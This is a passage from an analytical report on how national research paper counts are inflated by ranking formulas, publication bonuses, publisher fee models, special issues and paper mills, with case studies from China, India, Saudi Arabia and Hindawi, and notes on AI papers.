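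They report that China's output per person in the priority fields was on average 26% higher after 2006 than it would otherwise have been, and about 85% higher by 2022. There was no significant gap between the two groups of fields before 2006, which makes it more plausible that the plan caused the later gap. The estimated gain in citations is far larger, about 256% when converted in the same way. The results hold after excluding papers with authors in several countries and after controlling for the number of researchers in each field.

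The 26% is the rise in one plus the number of papers per million people, not in the number of papers itself. The researchers added one before taking logarithms so that they could keep cases with no papers. China started from well below one paper per million people in these journals, so the added one is much larger than the actual number. If a field goes from 0.1 papers per million people to 0.4, its output quadruples, but one plus the number rises only 27%, from 1.1 to 1.4. Citations are much more numerous than papers, so adding one affects them less, which is a large part of why the gain in citations looks so much bigger.

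An appendix to the study avoids this problem by using raw counts. In that version, the plan raised papers by 145% and citations by 65%, so average citations per paper in the priority fields fell relative to mathematics and economics. Across all six fields, China's papers and citations both grew about eightfold relative to the rest of the world. Its papers in these journals kept their standing as their number rose, but the claim that citations rose even more than output depends on the measure used.

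China's share of the articles in each field gives a simpler picture.

| Field | Priority in the 2006 plan | China, 2000–2005 | China, 2017–2022 | United States, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Yes | 2.4% | 36.4% | 20.8% |
| Physics | Yes | 2.1% | 23.5% | 24.2% |
| Biology | Yes | 0.8% | 11.9% | 42.3% |
| Medicine | Yes | 0.3% | 4.4% | 47.0% |
| Mathematics | No | 1.2% | 5.3% | 48.8% |
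| Economics | No | 0.2% | 1.8% | 63.9% |

China's share grew 11 to 15 times in the priority fields and about five to eight times in the others. Richer universities and more scientists with foreign training may explain the rapid growth outside the priority fields. The plan seems to have added to a rise that would have happened anyway.

This is still good evidence against the view that state targets increase only the number of papers. Someone who splits one study into three thin papers, or buys a fake one, will rarely get the results into *Cell*. China's rise in the best journals, especially in chemistry, is too large to dismiss as a product of bonuses. But the study does not cover lower-ranked journals. China published more SCI papers in 2019 alone than the whole world published in these 40 journals in 23 years. China may well have greatly increased both its excellent research and its output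 of papers that nobody needs.

The comparison fields are another weakness. Economics is politically sensitive in China, as Cozariuc and colleagues acknowledge, and might have grown slowly under any science plan. Universities also had separate reward systems for the social sciences, so the priority fields differ from economics in both SCI bonuses and state funding, and the estimate cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The researchers also chose the journals by their rank in 2026. A journal that rose because Chinese scientists published in it and cited it is more likely to be in the sample, which would exaggerate China's gains. And since only one country had the plan, the study's very small margins of error understate the uncertainty.

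### Can the result be applied to AI?

Computer science is not among the six fields, so the result doesn't transfer directly to AI. The study also covers only journals, while AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. A comparable study of AI could compare the growth of China's AI papers with that of its other computing papers, before and after the 2017 plan. It could then compare that difference with the one in other countries.

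A study that simply compared the years before and after 2017 could credit the plan with growth it did not cause, because the CNKI papers had almost disappeared from OpenAlex by 2016, which made the starting figure artificially low.

Government support for AI may also lead researchers to relabel their work. An engineer who has used the same statistical method for years then has a reason to call it machine learning in the next grant application and the next abstract. Stanford HAI identifies AI papers by searching titles and abstracts, so it would count the new paper even if it had left out the old ones. China's AI total would rise even though the engineer had done no more research and published no more papers. Comparing AI with the rest of computing would make the error worse, because each relabelled paper adds one to the AI total and removes one from the total for the rest of computing.

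## University rankings and the growth of Indian papers

Chinese universities demanded papers because state money depended on them, but in India the pressure comes more from university rankings, which help attract students and their fees. Indian politicians have wanted better results in global rankings for decades. Madhan (2026), who directs the library of a private Indian university, describes a prime minister and a president who often complained that no Indian university was in the world's top 200. In 2015 the government launched its own ranking, the National Institutional Ranking Framework (NIRF).

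### How papers become marks

NIRF's *India Rankings 2025* (2025), the official report on that year's ranking, explains that institutions receive marks under five headings, which NIRF weights and adds up to a score out of 100. Research has a weight of 0.30, the same as teaching. It consists of four parts:

| Part | Marks | Points in the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 35 | 10.5 |
| Citations | 35 | 10.5 |
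| Patents | 15 | 4.5 |
| Research projects | 15 | 4.5 |

The weights differ for some types of institution. For colleges, NIRF's *Methodology for Ranking of Academic Institutions in India* (2025) reduces the weight of research to 0.15. In the ranking of research institutions, papers alone are worth 15 points of the final score.

NIRF calculates the marks for papers as

PU = 35 × f(P/FRQ)

and NIRF calculates the marks for citations as

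QP = 20 × f(CC/FRQ) + 15 × f(TOP25P/P)

P is the number of papers, CC is the number of citations over three years, and TOP25P represents work in the most cited quarter. FRQ is the number of teachers, or one for every 15 students if that is higher, so a university can't improve its ratio by employing too few teachers. The 2025 ranking used papers from 2021 to 2023 in Scopus and Web of Science.

The function f turns each ratio into a fraction of the available marks. The published formulas don't define f, but an early version of NIRF's rules used percentiles. Under that method, a university with more papers per teacher than 60% of its competitors would get 60% of the available marks.

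Suppose a university has 500 teachers and 500 papers and scores 0.60 on all three ratios. It then adds 500 papers, which are cited less than the first 500. The scores in this example are invented, and f is a percentile.

| Ratio | Before | After | Marks before | Marks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per teacher | 1 (f = 0.60) | 2 (f = 0.80) | 21 | 28 |
| Citations per teacher | 9 (f = 0.60) | 13 (f = 0.70) | 12 | 14 |
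| Share of papers in the most cited quarter | 30% (f = 0.60) | 20% (f = 0.40) | 9 | 6 |
| Total | | | 42 | 48 |

The university gains six marks, or 1.8 points in the final score. It would need another 18 marks out of 100 in NIRF's survey of academics and employers to gain as much. The last ratio is the formula's safeguard against weak papers, but it has little effect. Even if the university's score on it fell to zero, the nine marks lost would only cancel the nine gained on the other two ratios.

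With percentile scoring, a university that publishes the same number of papers as before loses marks when its competitors publish more. If every university doubled its output, their ranks would stay the same, but India's paper count would double.

Joint papers also count more than once. In the 2025 report, the institutions eligible for the main ranking have a combined 611,693 papers, more than the 589,278 for all of India. NIRF attributes the excess to adding up papers institution by institution. If three Indian universities share a paper, each can claim it, which raises their scores without affecting the national count. A university's gain in NIRF therefore doesn't always inflate India's total.

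### Why private universities grew fastest

Private universities held 12 of the top 50 places by number of papers in 2015 and 25 in 2024, according to Madhan. Five of them had some of the most striking growth.

| University | Papers, 2015 | Papers, 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saveetha Institute of Medical and Technical Sciences | 749 | 12,140 | 16-fold |
| Lovely Professional University | 473 | 6,473 | 14-fold |
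| Chitkara University | 101 | 6,049 | 60-fold |
| Chandigarh University | 71 | 5,966 | 84-fold |
| Graphic Era University | 150 | 4,672 | 31-fold |

Together, the five universities increased their output from 1,544 papers to 35,300. India published 1.46 million papers in Scopus from 2020 to 2024, an average of 292,000 a year, so the five still account for only about 12% of a typical year's papers, and less if they often publish together.

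Very little outside research money supports this output. Saveetha reported about $370,000 in sponsored research funding, or about $30 for each paper it published in 2024. Lovely Professional University reported about $30,000, less than $5 a paper. The Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru received about $133 million and the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras about $116 million. Some research is cheap, and Saveetha and Lovely may pay for more of it out of tuition fees, but Madhan notes that their published accounts don't make clear whether they do.

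Under NIRF's formula, a university with no research grants loses at most 4.5 points for its lack of projects, but it can gain up to 21 from papers and citations. A university that lives on fees has good reason to pursue those points, because students use NIRF to choose where to study and more applicants bring in more money. A slightly better rank changes little for an IIT, which has far more applicants than places and gets much of its money from the government.

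This explanation fits the pattern, but Madhan does not test it. Some of these universities may also have hired many more teachers between 2015 and 2024, so papers per teacher would be a fairer measure than totals. The global rankings from Quacquarelli Symonds (QS) and Times Higher Education also matter to these universities. Like NIRF, they use citations, and the government celebrates good results in them.

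Many of the private universities in the top 50 pay their staff for papers and citations. The amount can depend on where a database lists the journal, the journal's average citations, or the university's own citation record. Chandigarh University reportedly pays 50 rupees, about £0.40, for each citation a paper receives. At that rate, 100 citations earn £40, which is small compared with the old Chinese bonuses. Unless the rules exclude self-citations, though, staff earn the same amount when a colleague cites their paper as when an outside researcher does.

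Indian government institutions have mostly avoided cash rewards. In 2019 government leaders proposed paying for papers and patents but dropped the idea, which a former director of IISc called a "hare-brained scheme". In China, by contrast, the state's favoured universities were among the first to pay.

### Other people's papers and Saudi affiliations

A university can also raise its paper count by getting its name onto papers that other institutions lead. Lokman Meho and Elie Akl, of the American University of Beirut, looked for signs of this in a study described by Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn papers. They found 80 universities that more than doubled their output of journal articles between 2019 and 2023, while average growth worldwide was 20%. In many fields the first author did most of the work, and at 14 of these universities the share of articles with one of their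 own researchers as first author also fell by more than 15 percentage points.

Six of the 14 universities are in Saudi Arabia and five are in India, including Saveetha, Chandigarh and Lovely Professional. Meho and Akl used the fall in first authorship to select these universities, so the fall can't also count as a finding about them. The number of "hyperprolific" authors, those with at least 40 articles in a year, is more informative. It rose from 23 in 2019 to 177 in 2023 across the 14 universities. Genuine collaboration could explain part of the rise, and the study didn't assess the papers' quality. None of the universities answered Retraction Watch's request for comment.

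Some Saudi institutions had offered researchers cash to list the institution as an affiliation. After an investigation exposed the practice, highly cited researchers began to cut their ties with Saudi universities. Such a deal can change national statistics even if the research stays the same. If a scientist in Spain adds a Saudi university to a paper, full counting gives Saudi Arabia a whole credit for work done in Spain. This raises d, the ratio of listed to published papers, in the formula for a country's paper count.

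Saudi Arabia is now India's second-largest research partner, after the United States. Madhan examined the seven Indian institutions whose output of highly cited papers (those in the top 10% of their field by citations) had grown most. The seven published 19,978 such papers from 2020 to 2024, and 58% had a foreign co-author. A co-author in Saudi Arabia appeared on 30% of those joint papers, or 18% of the total. The seven also wrote many papers with one another and with two Saudi universities, King Saud and King Khalid.

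The results are hard to reconcile with the funding, even though researchers in two countries can have good reasons to work together and joint papers usually get more citations. Among the top 50 institutions, 15 had at least 15% of their 2024 papers in the most cited 10%, and 13 of those 15 were private. Hindustan Times' *Galgotias outscores IISc on THE’s ‘research quality’ metric, raising questions* (2026) reported that Galgotias, a private university, had outscored IISc on Times Higher Education's measure of research quality.

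Self-citation may explain some of these figures. At 14 of the top 50 institutions, at least 15% of citations came from the institution's own papers in two or more years between 2015 and 2024. Saveetha has the most institutional self-citations and the most retractions in India. It dismisses the criticism as inconsequential and has taken legal action against critics, but the court did not side with it.

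### The Research Integrity Risk Index

In *Gaming the Metrics?*, Meho later proposed the Research Integrity Risk Index to screen universities for such problems. The original version combines a university's retractions per 1,000 articles with the share of its articles in journals that Scopus or Web of Science has since removed for poor quality. It puts both rates on a common scale, averages them, and sorts universities into bands, the worst of which is "red flag".

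The share of papers in delisted journals complements the retraction rate, because retractions are slow and depend on someone complaining. A university could publish thousands of weak papers and have few retractions, but it would have trouble keeping all of them out of journals that are later delisted. Because both measures are rates, a university would also find it harder to improve its score by publishing more.

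A bad score is a reason to look more closely at a university, but it doesn't prove misconduct. Some researchers published in a journal years before Web of Science dropped it. Web of Science and Scopus also disagree about which journals to drop. According to Madhan, Web of Science has removed or suspended three large journals, *Chemosphere*, *Science of the Total Environment* and *Heliyon*, while Scopus still lists them. Elsevier owns Scopus and publishes all three journals.

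### 6,239 names or six

India has far more researchers on an automatically compiled list of top scientists than on a screened one. The 2025 World's Top 2% Scientists list, which an algorithm compiles from Scopus, includes 6,239 researchers in India. The 2025 Highly Cited Researchers list has six. That list uses Web of Science, considers only the top 1% of papers by citations, and adds a human review to exclude people with abnormal publication or citation patterns.

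| Country | Top 2% list | Highly Cited Researchers | Names on the first list for each name on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 31,685 | 1,423 | 22 |
| United States | 73,018 | 2,658 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 18,132 | 570 | 32 |
| Japan | 5,713 | 90 | 63 |
| Brazil | 1,461 | 16 | 91 |
| Pakistan | 942 | 3 | 314 |
| India | 6,239 | 6 | 1,040 |

Missing the second list doesn't mean that the other 6,233 Indian researchers are frauds. That list is about 33 times shorter, and a stricter threshold is bound to hurt countries with many solid researchers and few stars. Brazil is a useful comparison for that reason. If India had the same ratio between the two lists as Brazil, it would have about 68 Highly Cited Researchers. The stricter threshold therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, but the lists use different databases, and the figures don't show how many Indians the reviewers excluded.

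China has 13% of the names on the top 2% list and 20% of those on the screened list, the best ratio in the table. This is a reason not to assume that whatever inflates India's numbers also inflates those of China's best-known scientists.

### Retractions and the NIRF penalty

In 2025, journals retracted 161 papers from colleges affiliated with Anna University, a public university in Chennai. Nearly half were in computing. These colleges teach their own students, while the university sets the curriculum and awards the degrees. The problem therefore extends beyond the large private universities. Retraction Watch recorded 887 Indian retractions that year, so these colleges may account for almost a fifth of the national total.

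Anna University's score for citations per teacher in the QS global ranking rose from 30 in 2022 to a perfect 100 in 2025, then fell in 2026. IISc lost its own perfect score in 2025 after seven years. Madhan finds it hard to believe that the two institutions were briefly level, given how much they differ in structure and resources. Neither the QS scores nor the retraction figures show whether the retracted papers contributed to Anna's rise.

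NIRF now deducts marks for retractions. Its official report lists the penalty among the changes introduced in the 2025 ranking, which came out on 4 September, and applies it to the overall, university, engineering and research institution rankings. However, Press Trust of India's *NIRF to introduce negative marking for retracted papers, poor quality research* (2025) reported on 3 October that the penalty would come "soon" and that officials were still drafting the rules. Since 2024, NIRF has also excluded citations that an institution's papers make to one another.

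NIRF has not published how it calculates the penalty. Its 2025 formulas for research institutions, one of the four groups affected, contain no term for retractions. The best available description comes from Anil Sahashrabudhe, who chairs the agency that runs the ranking, in an interview republished by Science Chronicle as *NIRF to award mild penalty this year to institutions for retractions*. He said the penalty covers papers retracted in the last three calendar years and the citations to them, and that it would be mild in 2025 and harsher in 2026. Careers360, an education news site, reported that the formula uses either the number or the percentage of retractions.

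It matters whether the penalty is based on the number of retractions or the percentage of papers retracted. Suppose one university has 60 retractions among 12,000 papers and another has five among 500. A penalty based on the number would be twelve times as large for the first university, while one based on the percentage would be twice as large for the second.

A penalty for retractions deters universities only if it is large enough. If journals eventually retract 2% of the papers that a university adds to improve its rank, the university must lose credit for 50 papers per retraction to wipe out the gain. Cancelling credit for only the retracted papers would leave 98% of the gain. But a heavy penalty also gives a university that finds a fraudulent paper a reason not to tell the journal.

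According to Jagran Josh's *NIRF Ranking 2026 Delayed Over Retracted Research Papers* (2026), NIRF never disclosed how many institutions lost marks in 2025. The 2026 ranking, normally published in August or September, was late because officials were investigating a large number of retracted papers. They were tightening the penalty and considering a ban on repeat offenders from 2027. The ranking had still not appeared on 12 October, when Jagran Josh's *NIRF Ranking 2026 (Today) Live* (2026) last reported on it.

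The growth in Indian papers slowed before NIRF excluded self-citations or penalized retractions, so neither measure can have caused the slowdown, although NIRF suggests that its measures did. The number of papers rose 10.0% between the periods covered by the 2023 and 2024 rankings and 4.2% between those covered by the 2024 and 2025 rankings. The last of these periods ended in 2023.

### The case for the rankings

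Universities objected that they should not suffer for the misconduct of individual researchers. Sahashrabudhe replied that an institution that takes credit for its researchers' papers should also accept the blame. This is reasonable when a university pays for large numbers of papers, but less fair when its researchers withdrew a paper after an honest mistake. Sahashrabudhe says, however, that most Indian retractions now involve unethical practices.

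A better defence of the rankings is that they drew teaching institutions into research. KPMG's *National Institutional Ranking Framework (NIRF) 2025 Category-specific ranking analysis* (2025) reports that participation rose from 2,426 institutions in 2016 to 7,692 in 2025. Among engineering institutions, the share of teachers with a doctorate rose from 28% in 2017 to 48% in 2025. This is a more substantial change than a rise in papers, because a doctorate takes years and usually involves some research. KPMG also finds that the number of research projects at the top 25 institutions doubled in five years, but concludes that the quantity of research often outweighs the quality in NIRF.

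Some of the official figures also support the defence. From 2021 to 2023, papers from the top 100 institutions in the overall ranking received an average of 8.9 citations, and those from the other 1,657 received 8.5. The gap would probably be bigger if the lower-ranked institutions had produced mostly worthless papers, unless they had also inflated their citations. They didn't publish many papers either, averaging 160 per institution over the three years, or slightly less than one per teacher. Most Indian institutions publish far fewer papers than Saveetha or Chandigarh.

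The government also makes a weaker argument. It told Parliament that the number of Indian institutions in the QS ranking had risen from 11 to 52 since NIRF began, as The Pioneer's *Indian institutions on QS global rankings rise from 11 to 52* (2026) reported. QS rewards citations per teacher, so the same behaviour that raises a university's NIRF score can raise its QS score. The increase is therefore poor evidence that NIRF has improved research.

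### How much of this is AI?

India published 17,000 AI papers in 2023, up from fewer than 4,000 a decade earlier, according to Analytics India Magazine's *AI Sparks India’s Research Boom but Threat to Quality Looms*. That total doesn't separate private universities from public ones, and neither Madhan nor Meho and Akl report AI papers separately. The evidence linking the rankings to India's AI count therefore comes from figures for computing as a whole.

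The Anna University retractions are the most direct evidence for that link. The types of paper that private universities publish are also suggestive. Meho and Akl count 2,281 journal articles from Chandigarh University in 2023, while Madhan counts 5,966 papers from it in 2024. For Lovely Professional University, the figures are 2,219 and 6,473. One year's growth is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Much of the rest is probably conference papers, a normal way to publish in computing.

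Machine learning also suits a university that needs many papers and has little money. An author can take a public dataset, apply a standard model that no one has tried on it, and report the accuracy. An anonymous commenter on Retraction Watch's article, who claimed to be a student at one of the 14 universities, wrote that most papers there were of this kind. The comment is unverified and can't be used to estimate how common such papers are.

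In Stanford HAI's data for 2024, India led the United States by only about 670 AI papers, less than 2% of what the five fast-growing private universities published that year. If pressure to rise in university rankings produced even that many additional AI papers, India would have been behind the United States without it.

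## Publishers' income from volume

Universities can reward extra papers only if journals and conferences have room to publish them. Publishers have added much more room since about 2016, and the fastest-growing ones earn a fee for each paper.

### What one more paper earns

Under the older subscription model, libraries pay for a journal and authors usually publish for free. With open access, anyone can read a paper for free, and the author or the author's institution often pays the publisher an article processing charge. "Gold" journals publish only open-access papers. "Hybrid" journals charge for subscriptions but also sell open access for individual papers.

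As an invented example, suppose two journals each receive 800 manuscripts a year, publish 200 of them and take in $400,000. One earns this from subscriptions and the other from a fee of $2,000 per published paper. Each has fixed costs of $100,000 and spends $700 on every paper it publishes. Both then start accepting half of their manuscripts instead of a quarter.

| | Subscriptions, 200 papers | Subscriptions, 400 papers | Fees, 200 papers | Fees, 400 papers |
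|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Costs | $240,000 | $380,000 | $240,000 | $380,000 |
| Profit | $160,000 | $20,000 | $160,000 | $420,000 |

The journal that charges fees makes 2.6 times as much profit without receiving any more manuscripts, while the subscription journal loses most of its profit.

In practice, the contrast between subscription publishers and fee-funded journals is less sharp. Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024) point out in *The strain on scientific publishing* that subscription publishers also use their growing number of papers to bargain for higher prices, so they too earn more from volume, but later. A fee-funded journal can also ruin itself by publishing bad papers, because databases may drop it, and authors who need a publication in a listed journal will then leave.

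The case of *Finance Research Letters* suggests how much a subscription publisher can gain from publishing more papers. Elsevier replaced the journal's founding editor in 2014. *Owning What Can Quit* (Cumming, 2026) reports that the journal's output then rose about 3.8-fold relative to comparable finance journals, and that its estimated revenue rose from $0.37 million in 2013 to $1.86 million in 2018. Citations per paper did not change significantly, so the extra papers were not obviously worse. Cumming was one of the incoming editors and has since had a dispute with Elsevier over another matter.

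Income from fees has grown quickly. Matthias, Schares and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access*, multiplied each journal's list price by the number of open-access papers it published. They estimate that spending rose from $0.9 billion in 2019 to $3.7 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. The method ignores discounts, and earlier research that they cite found list prices about 20% above what institutions paid. The data for two of the publishers also begin only in 2021. Each of these problems is far too small to explain a fourfold rise.

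MDPI, a Swiss publisher of gold journals, earned the most from fees in 2023, with $682 million, according to *Estimating global article processing charges paid to six publishers for open access* (2024). Elsevier came second with $583 million, although it had published nearly twice as many papers as MDPI in 2022.

### Special issues and guest editors

A journal's regular editors can handle only so many manuscripts, so a publisher that wants more papers can use special issues. The journal announces a theme and appoints a guest editor, often a researcher with no other tie to the journal, who invites authors and oversees peer review. A journal can appoint 100 guest editors in a year. If each brings in ten papers at $2,000 per paper, the journal earns $2 million.

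Hanson and colleagues counted articles in journals that both Scopus and Web of Science list, and collected data on special issues and review times from publishers and their websites. The annual number of articles rose by 47% between 2016 and 2022, from about 1.92 million to 2.82 million.

| Publisher | Articles, 2022 | Growth since 2016 | Share in special issues | Days from submission to acceptance | Rejection rate |
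|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 498,000 | 41% | not available | 134 | 71% |
| MDPI | 264,000 | 1,080% | 88% | 37 | 40% |
| Springer | 251,000 | 52% | 3% | 157 | not available |
| Wiley | 237,000 | 36% | 5% | 145 | not available |
| Frontiers | 114,000 | 675% | 69% | 72 | 48% |
| BMC | 44,000 | 73% | 10% | 162 | not available |
| Hindawi | 39,000 | 139% | 62% | 83 | 74% |
| PLOS | 19,000 | −23% | 1% | 198 | 59% |

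MDPI, Frontiers and Hindawi, which publish mostly through special issues, account for about 40% of the world's growth in papers over those six years. Special issues let publishers grow quickly, and fees make that growth profitable. BMC and PLOS also depend on fees, but BMC grew only somewhat faster than the traditional publishers, and PLOS shrank.

A journal can grow by attracting more submissions as well as by rejecting fewer, which is all the worked example above assumed. MDPI's rejection rate fell from 48% to 40%, but the rate at Frontiers rose by 14 percentage points while its output grew almost eightfold, so Frontiers must have received far more manuscripts. A high rejection rate doesn't guarantee careful review, since Hindawi reported rejecting 74% of its submissions in 2022, when paper mills were already exploiting its special issues. Still, at both Hindawi and MDPI, the journals with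 more special-issue papers had lower rejection rates.

Review times at the three publishers became shorter and more uniform. Hanson and colleagues would expect the length of rigorous review to vary widely, because some revisions need only a new paragraph and others need months of experiments. This argument is weaker in computing than in biology, because a reviewer's request in computing may mean rerunning a program.

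Newer data suggest that most publishers have since become slower to accept papers. Petrou, a former Springer Nature analyst who now runs the consultancy Scholarly Intelligence, looked at eight million papers from 16 large publishers, excluding MDPI, and found that acceptance took nine days longer in 2024 than in 2014. Of 12 publishers checked separately, 11 were slower in late 2024 than in early 2021. Petrou attributes this to a shortage of editors and reviewers and to extra fraud checks. The slowdown has not reduced publishers' income. Matthias and colleagues estimate that spending on gold journals rose another 43% after inflation between 2022 and 2025.

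### Hindawi under Wiley

Hindawi, founded in Cairo in 1997, was one of the first publishers to make all its journals open access. The American publisher Wiley bought it in January 2021 for $298 million. According to Wiley's press release, *Wiley Announces the Acquisition of Hindawi*, Hindawi then had more than 200 journals and about $40 million in yearly revenue, which was growing by 50% a year. Wiley paid more than seven times that revenue, which made sense only if Hindawi kept growing. Wiley expected much of the growth to come from China, where over 65% of Hindawi's authors already worked, as Information Today Europe's *Wiley doubles down on OA by acquiring Hindawi* reported.

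Wiley's purchase of Hindawi went to plan at first. In 2022 Wiley's chief executive, Brian Napack, told investors that Hindawi's output had risen 36% in a year, with "exceptional margins". But Zhang (2023), in *Is Hindawi "well-positioned for revitalization?"*, a guest post on a blog about research integrity, reports that from 2021 volunteers posted thousands of critical comments about papers in hundreds of special issues. One special issue on AI in healthcare contained an article on the ideological education of the Chinese Communist Party that had been submitted and peer reviewed in a single day.

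Computing journals were among the worst affected. Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022) reports that Nick Wise, a Cambridge researcher who investigated *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*, proposed treating a tenfold rise in a journal's output as a warning sign. In another case, a professor used a former student's email account to edit special issues of two journals, one of them *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience*. Most of the nearly 300 articles in the two issues were nonsense.

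Wiley announced about 500 retractions in September 2022 and lost $9 million in revenue by pausing special issues from mid-October to mid-January, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems*. In March 2023 Web of Science dropped 19 Hindawi journals. Wiley closed four Hindawi journals that spring, including *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience*, but Zhang found that all four kept publishing questionable articles after the closures were announced.

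By December 2023 Hindawi had retracted more than 8,000 articles in a year, more than Retraction Watch had recorded from all publishers combined in any earlier year. Wiley then announced it would drop the Hindawi name and merge the remaining 200 or so journals into its own list. Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023) reported that Wiley expected to lose $35 million to $40 million in revenue that fiscal year. This is about as much as Hindawi's revenue when Wiley bought it.

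Wiley and its critics disagree about the cause. In *Addressing Paper Mills and a Way Forward for Journal Security* (2023), published in The Scholarly Kitchen, a company executive blamed fraudulent outside editors who had got around its procedures. Zhang replies that a publisher that earns a fee on every article has less reason to check them, and asks why those editors kept their positions long after the volunteers' warnings. Both explanations can be right, since the fraud came from outside, but Wiley had let outside editors decide what to publish and earned more when they accepted more articles.

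The retractions themselves have little effect on national paper counts. Petrou puts China's output at 1.2 million papers in 2024, so even if all 8,000 retracted articles had been Chinese, they would equal less than 1% of that year's total. Weak but genuine papers that special issues made room for could have a larger effect, and no one will retract them.

### Conference proceedings and selective AI conferences

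AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, but Hanson and colleagues' data cover only journals. Conference papers reach readers in two different ways.

Many conferences publish their papers in a proceedings series run by a publisher such as IEEE (a professional body for engineers), Springer or IOP Publishing. The organisers choose the papers, and the publisher produces the volume and lists it in its catalogue under a name that universities recognise. Terms vary, but organisers typically cover the cost from registration fees, and each accepted paper usually brings in at least one paying author. At a hypothetical fee of $300, accepting 200 more papers would bring in another $60,000. As with a special issue, the publisher can publish more papers without hiring editors, but here the people who select the papers may also need the money to cover their costs.

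The publisher's name is not a reliable sign of high or low quality. IEEE and Springer publish papers from the main computer vision conferences, which are highly selective, and from meetings that accept nearly everything, so a count by publisher would group the two together.

NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, publishes its own proceedings and charges no fee per paper, although authors pay to attend. Its main track has still grown very fast, from about 9,500 submissions and 1,900 accepted papers in 2020 to 21,575 submissions and 5,290 accepted papers (24.5%) in 2025. For the January 2026 conference of AAAI, an American AI society, the organisers sent 23,680 papers to reviewers and accepted 4,167 (17.6%). About 20,000 of the roughly 29,000 papers first submitted there came from China, which shows how much Chinese researchers want to publish at AAAI but not how often their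 papers are accepted.

The number of papers accepted at NeurIPS almost tripled in five years, though no one there earns a publication fee, so publishers' fees can't explain all the growth in AI papers. Authors still have their own incentives, since a NeurIPS paper helps a student get a job whether or not the study needed to be a separate paper.

Selective conferences also account for a small share of national paper counts. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, and the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS in 2025 equal about 2% of that total. Ten conferences of that size would supply about a fifth. Most of the papers counted in national rankings appear elsewhere, often in outlets that can expand much more easily.

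### What China spends on fees

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Monitoring of global OA journals and article processing charges in 2024* that Chinese researchers spent about 6.474 billion yuan on article processing charges for 313,500 papers in 2024, up 22% from 2023. News reports often give the total as $909 million. Li used this figure in *China Daily* a few months after the study came out, crediting the National Science Library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where the study was done. The two figures match at 7.12 yuan to the dollar, close to the average exchange rate for 2024.

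Peng and colleagues estimated the figure from the Science Citation Index and journals' websites, so it probably reflects advertised prices and misses discounts. It implies an average of about $2,900 a paper, slightly less than the "more than $3,000" that Li reports, perhaps because Li's figure is an average across journals instead of papers.

An earlier report in the same series, *A briefing report on monitoring the global open access journals and APCs* (2023), estimated spending of 4.3 billion yuan on 269,800 papers in 2022. If the two reports count papers in the same way, spending rose by about 50% in two years while the number of papers rose by only 16%, so most of the extra money went on higher fees per paper.

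In early 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences told its more than 50,000 researchers that it would stop paying the highest publication fees from 1 March. The limit applies to about 30 fully open-access journals that charge more than $5,000, according to *CAS reportedly restricts funding for high-APC open access journals*, a notice from the publishers' trade association, STM. UKSG's *Major Chinese funder to stop paying fees for 30 open-access journals* (2026), which quotes the original report in *Science*, lists *Nature Communications*, *Cell Reports* and *Science Advances* among them. Researchers can still pay from other funds. In April STM noted that the Academy had made no official announcement and that STM was trying to arrange a meeting.

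This limit will save money but may not reduce the number of papers, and could increase it. A laboratory with $50,000 for fees can publish ten papers at $5,000 each or 25 at $2,000. The 2022 briefing report found that Chinese authors already favoured international journals with low fees and large volumes, which the $5,000 limit doesn't affect. Chemistry World reports that the draft policy also bars payments to more than 100 journals that the Academy suspects of problems with research integrity, whatever they charge. This ban is more likely to hold down the number of papers.

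### Is demand the real cause?

Publishers reply that they are meeting demand that others created. Petrou, who makes the most detailed case for this, points out that China's output grew by 11.3% a year from 2015 to 2024, while US output grew by 0.5%. Researchers in both countries had access to the same publishers. China's economy was growing and the country was spending a larger share of it on research, so more papers were bound to follow. *The wider context*, Springer Nature's account of open access in China, likewise links the rise in Chinese open-access papers to the rise in Chinese research.

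Ghildiyal and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese government spent $133 billion on research in 2023. Publication fees of $909 million equal about 0.7% of that, so the fees are a minor research cost and the research budget is the more plausible cause of growth.

But Petrou's figures are also consistent with some inflation. The number of papers per Chinese researcher rose by 4.7% a year between 2015 and 2022. If that rate held until 2024, it accounts for more than two fifths of the growth in papers, and the growing number of researchers accounts for the rest. Petrou takes the rise in papers per researcher as a sign that a young research system is maturing. Better equipment could well have made Chinese scientists more productive, but dividing one study into several papers would raise the same ratio.

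Demand also can't explain why publishers grew so unevenly. PLOS and MDPI both offered the same authors open access for a fee, but between 2016 and 2022 PLOS shrank by 23% while MDPI grew almost twelvefold.

In 2023, Web of Science dropped the Hindawi journals and a very large MDPI journal, which provides a rough test of whether journal capacity affects the number of papers. If demand alone set that number, Chinese authors should have published elsewhere. In Springer Nature's figures, China's gold open-access papers rose from 153,709 in 2020 to 281,338 in 2022, fell to 261,760 in 2023, and recovered to 294,509 in 2024. The National Science Library's figures imply growth of about 2% in 2023, down from 44% the year before. The two sources differ on whether output fell, but in both the rapid growth stopped for a year. China's pandemic wave at the end of 2022 may have contributed, and some authors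 probably moved to subscription journals, which neither series counts.

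## Fraudulent and machine-written papers

As publishers grew, fake papers had more places to appear. In the formula N = d × (p × R + F), F is the number of papers with no real research behind them. No one can count these papers directly, because their sellers hide them among genuine ones. Researchers can only count those already caught and estimate the rest.

### How a paper mill works

A paper mill often has a manuscript, or at least a title, before it has any authors. Its staff may copy or slightly alter an existing study, or invent the data. The mill then advertises the title and sells places on the author list. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements, most of them for authorship, from seven businesses in countries including India, Russia and Ukraine. The median price was $788 for first author and $420 for fifth. At the median prices, a paper with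 five authors would bring in about $3,000.

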